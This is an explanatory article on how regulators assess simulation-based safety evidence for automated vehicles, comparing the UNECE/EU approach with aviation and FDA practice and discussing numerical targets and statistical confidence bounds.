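The global regulation now requires virtual, track and road testing and a safety case, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must show that their track and road tests are credible, as well as their simulations. A proposed amendment from June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

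The draft prescribes no single performance figure, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. A UN session report published by GlobalAutoRegs describes both drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Much will therefore depend on how authorities interpret the texts. A draft guidance document, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), is meant to harmonise their interpretations.

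The UN forum is also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in other vehicle regulations. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have made a proposal based on Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the open questions include how qualified the authorities must be, how many levels of credibility to define, and how to handle uncertainties and safety margins. A statistical check partly answers the last question because it quantifies the sampling error.

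### After a software update

Retraining voids the carmaker's bound on p. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to give the approved software an identifier and to change that identifier when a new version alters the system's function. The manufacturer must also follow UN Regulation 156, which governs how manufacturers manage updates. Changes to sensors or their installation require notice to the authority and a further assessment.

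The regulation doesn't state how many simulated runs the manufacturer must repeat after retraining. It also lets the manufacturer carry over results from earlier credibility assessments. This is reasonable for a tyre model but risky for rendered images, because their validity depends on the network. For every new version of the network, the manufacturer should therefore repeat at least the comparison between photographs and rendered images, in addition to the test campaign.

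After approval, the manufacturer must report without delay any critical occurrence, such as a collision in which somebody needs medical help. Once a year, it must also show that the vehicles perform on the road consistently with the assessment made before approval. If the simulator underestimated the risk, these reports may reveal it, but only after the vehicles have been exposed to that risk.

### Aviation: numbers for the aircraft, process for the software

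Under European certification guidance for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware from the failure rates of its parts. For software, they follow the standard DO-178C, which requires more demanding development and verification work the worse the consequences of an error would be, but doesn't require them to estimate a failure rate.

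Neural networks don't fit this scheme well, because engineers can't trace each part of a trained network back to a written requirement. The European aviation regulator, EASA, addressed this in non-binding guidance, a concept paper on machine learning whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Under this guidance, applicants should use data that represent the operating conditions, so an applicant who tests on rendered images would have to show that they are representative too. Applicants should also provide quantifiable bounds on how well a network's performance carries over from the data to operation. This comes close to a statistical check, but applicants have to find a suitable bound themselves.

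In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of proposed provisions on trustworthy AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began joint work on the subject in 2019. Their project, ARP6983/ED-324, is a process standard in the tradition of DO-178C, so it covers how a team develops and verifies a learned component and doesn't set a single failure rate for all such components.

### Medicine: a simulator that replaced animal trials

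In November 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on the credibility of computational models for medical devices. As in the EU's vehicle regulation, the amount of evidence depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The applicant sets goals for the model's credibility, then gathers the evidence and submits it for FDA review. The guidance sets no general probability or confidence level. It covers models based on physical or biological mechanisms and excludes those based purely on machine learning.

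The FDA lets the manufacturer of a device that contains AI submit a plan for updates in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Vehicle regulators could learn from this procedure. A schedule that divides δ among successive versions of a network would fit well in such a plan.

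In 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials of algorithms for an artificial pancreas. Such an algorithm reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. Researchers would normally have had to test it on animals before trying it on people.

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues described the simulator in 2009. It contained 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Their characteristics came from data on real people and covered the variation seen among people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator also modeled glucose sensor errors and how pumps deliver insulin. The researchers had compared its after-meal glucose curves with those of real patients.

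If the 300 virtual patients were a random sample and an algorithm kept all of them safe, we could be 99% confident that its success rate was at least 98.5%. This calculation covers only sampling error, and it is invalid if developers tune their algorithms on the same 300 patients. The FDA's decision didn't depend on such a figure. Success in the simulator allowed researchers to proceed to closely supervised human trials, which could still reveal problems the simulator had missed. A 2013 version of the simulator improved the model of low blood sugar, one of the main dangers of giving too much insulin.

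The decision is therefore a precedent for using simulation to justify the next, limited stage of testing, but not for putting a product on the market based on simulation alone. Human physiology also changes more slowly than vehicle software, so researchers could reuse one validated model for many algorithms.

### The dispute over numerical targets

Supporters of numerical targets can point out that the present rules leave much to the manufacturer. If each company chooses its own acceptance criterion and simulator tolerance, outsiders can't easily compare two approved vehicles. A stated rate with a confidence level also makes weak evidence easier to spot, because the lower bound on p depends on whether the company ran 50 simulations or 50,000, while "we tested extensively" could describe either.

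The main objection is that testing can't show the rates that matter most. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. To show the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour with 99% confidence, the carmaker would need 46 million hours without a fatality, or about 15,000 shuttles operating for 3,000 hours each. In simulation, that would take 16.6 billion ten-second runs, or about 140,000 years on one machine at 4.5 minutes per run.

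Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can greatly reduce the number of runs, but they don't make the simulator more accurate. To support a claim of one fatality in ten million hours, the simulator's error in estimating that rate would have to be smaller than the rate itself, and nobody can check this without a comparable amount of real driving.

A numerical target can also be less strict than it looks if the regulator doesn't fix the input distribution. Because p depends on the share of rain, a manufacturer could influence the verdict on a 0.99 target by choosing that share.

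These are good reasons not to rely on a single number, but process evidence has its own weakness. No accepted formula converts a well-run development process into a failure rate, so an authority can't tell from an audit whether the risk is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. That leaves open how a manufacturer should measure performance and how certain the measurement has to be.

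Staged deployment limits the harm while evidence from real operation accumulates. The EU's small-series limit has this effect, whether or not lawmakers intended it. Suppose 1,500 shuttles each operate for 3,000 hours in their first year without a fatality. The carmaker can claim, at 99% confidence, that the fatality rate is below about 10⁻⁶ per hour. That bound is still ten times the indicative figure, but far lower than any a test track could establish. Less serious events, such as hard braking, happen more often, so they can reveal a problem sooner.

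Claims about components require a much more manageable number of runs, in the hundreds for 99% reliability and the thousands for 99.9%. An authority could therefore reasonably require a confidence level for every component failure rate that a manufacturer reports, even if it sets no target. This would add little work for honest manufacturers, and it would prevent them from presenting 50 runs without a failure as proof that a component almost never fails.

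### A submission for the distance estimator

The EU regulation divides the shuttle's documents into three parts. A short information document becomes part of the approval, and its template has a line for the uncertainty of the results. A fuller package goes to the authority, which must keep it available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps confidential analyses itself but must let the authority inspect them. The simulation handbook is in addition to these three parts.

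The carmaker's evidence for the distance estimator could look like this. The figures are invented, and assume that the plan allowed only one attempt.

| Part of the submission | Carmaker's entry |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | the shuttle's route, rated weather, a car 5 to 80 m ahead |
| Overall acceptance criterion | at most 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, with an explanation of how the perception contract contributes to it |
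| Scenarios | the Scenic program, the source of each distribution, and separate results for dry and rainy weather |
| Simulated result | 1,058 runs, none with an error above 7% |
| Comparison with reality | 1,058 measured drives and their simulated twins; the largest real error never exceeded the simulated one by more than 3 percentage points |
| Supported claim | error within 10% in at least 99% of runs, at 99% confidence |
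| Uncertainty not covered by the 99% | the true share of rain, and conditions missing from the measured drives |
| Physical tests | the required track tests, with the simulator's prediction for each one recorded beforehand |
| Software | the official identifier, linked to a checksum of the network's weights |
| Monitoring | yearly comparison of the camera's estimates with radar measurements |

An authority would probably notice two gaps. The contract covers only cars, but the required tests also use motorcycles and bicycles, so the carmaker needs further contracts for those. The carmaker also has to explain how the vehicle can meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour when its perception component may fail in 1% of runs.

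Suppose the shuttle closes in on a car 20 times an hour and each approach counts as one run. The contract then allows one inaccurate estimate every five hours. Even if no other hazard existed, at most one in two million of these errors could be allowed to lead to a death. The perception campaign can't show this, so the carmaker needs other evidence, such as a proof that the braking controller tolerates most errors, and tests of a separate radar that stops the shuttle when the camera is wrong. If heavy rain can mislead both the camera and the radar, the authority should ask for runs in which both face the same rain.
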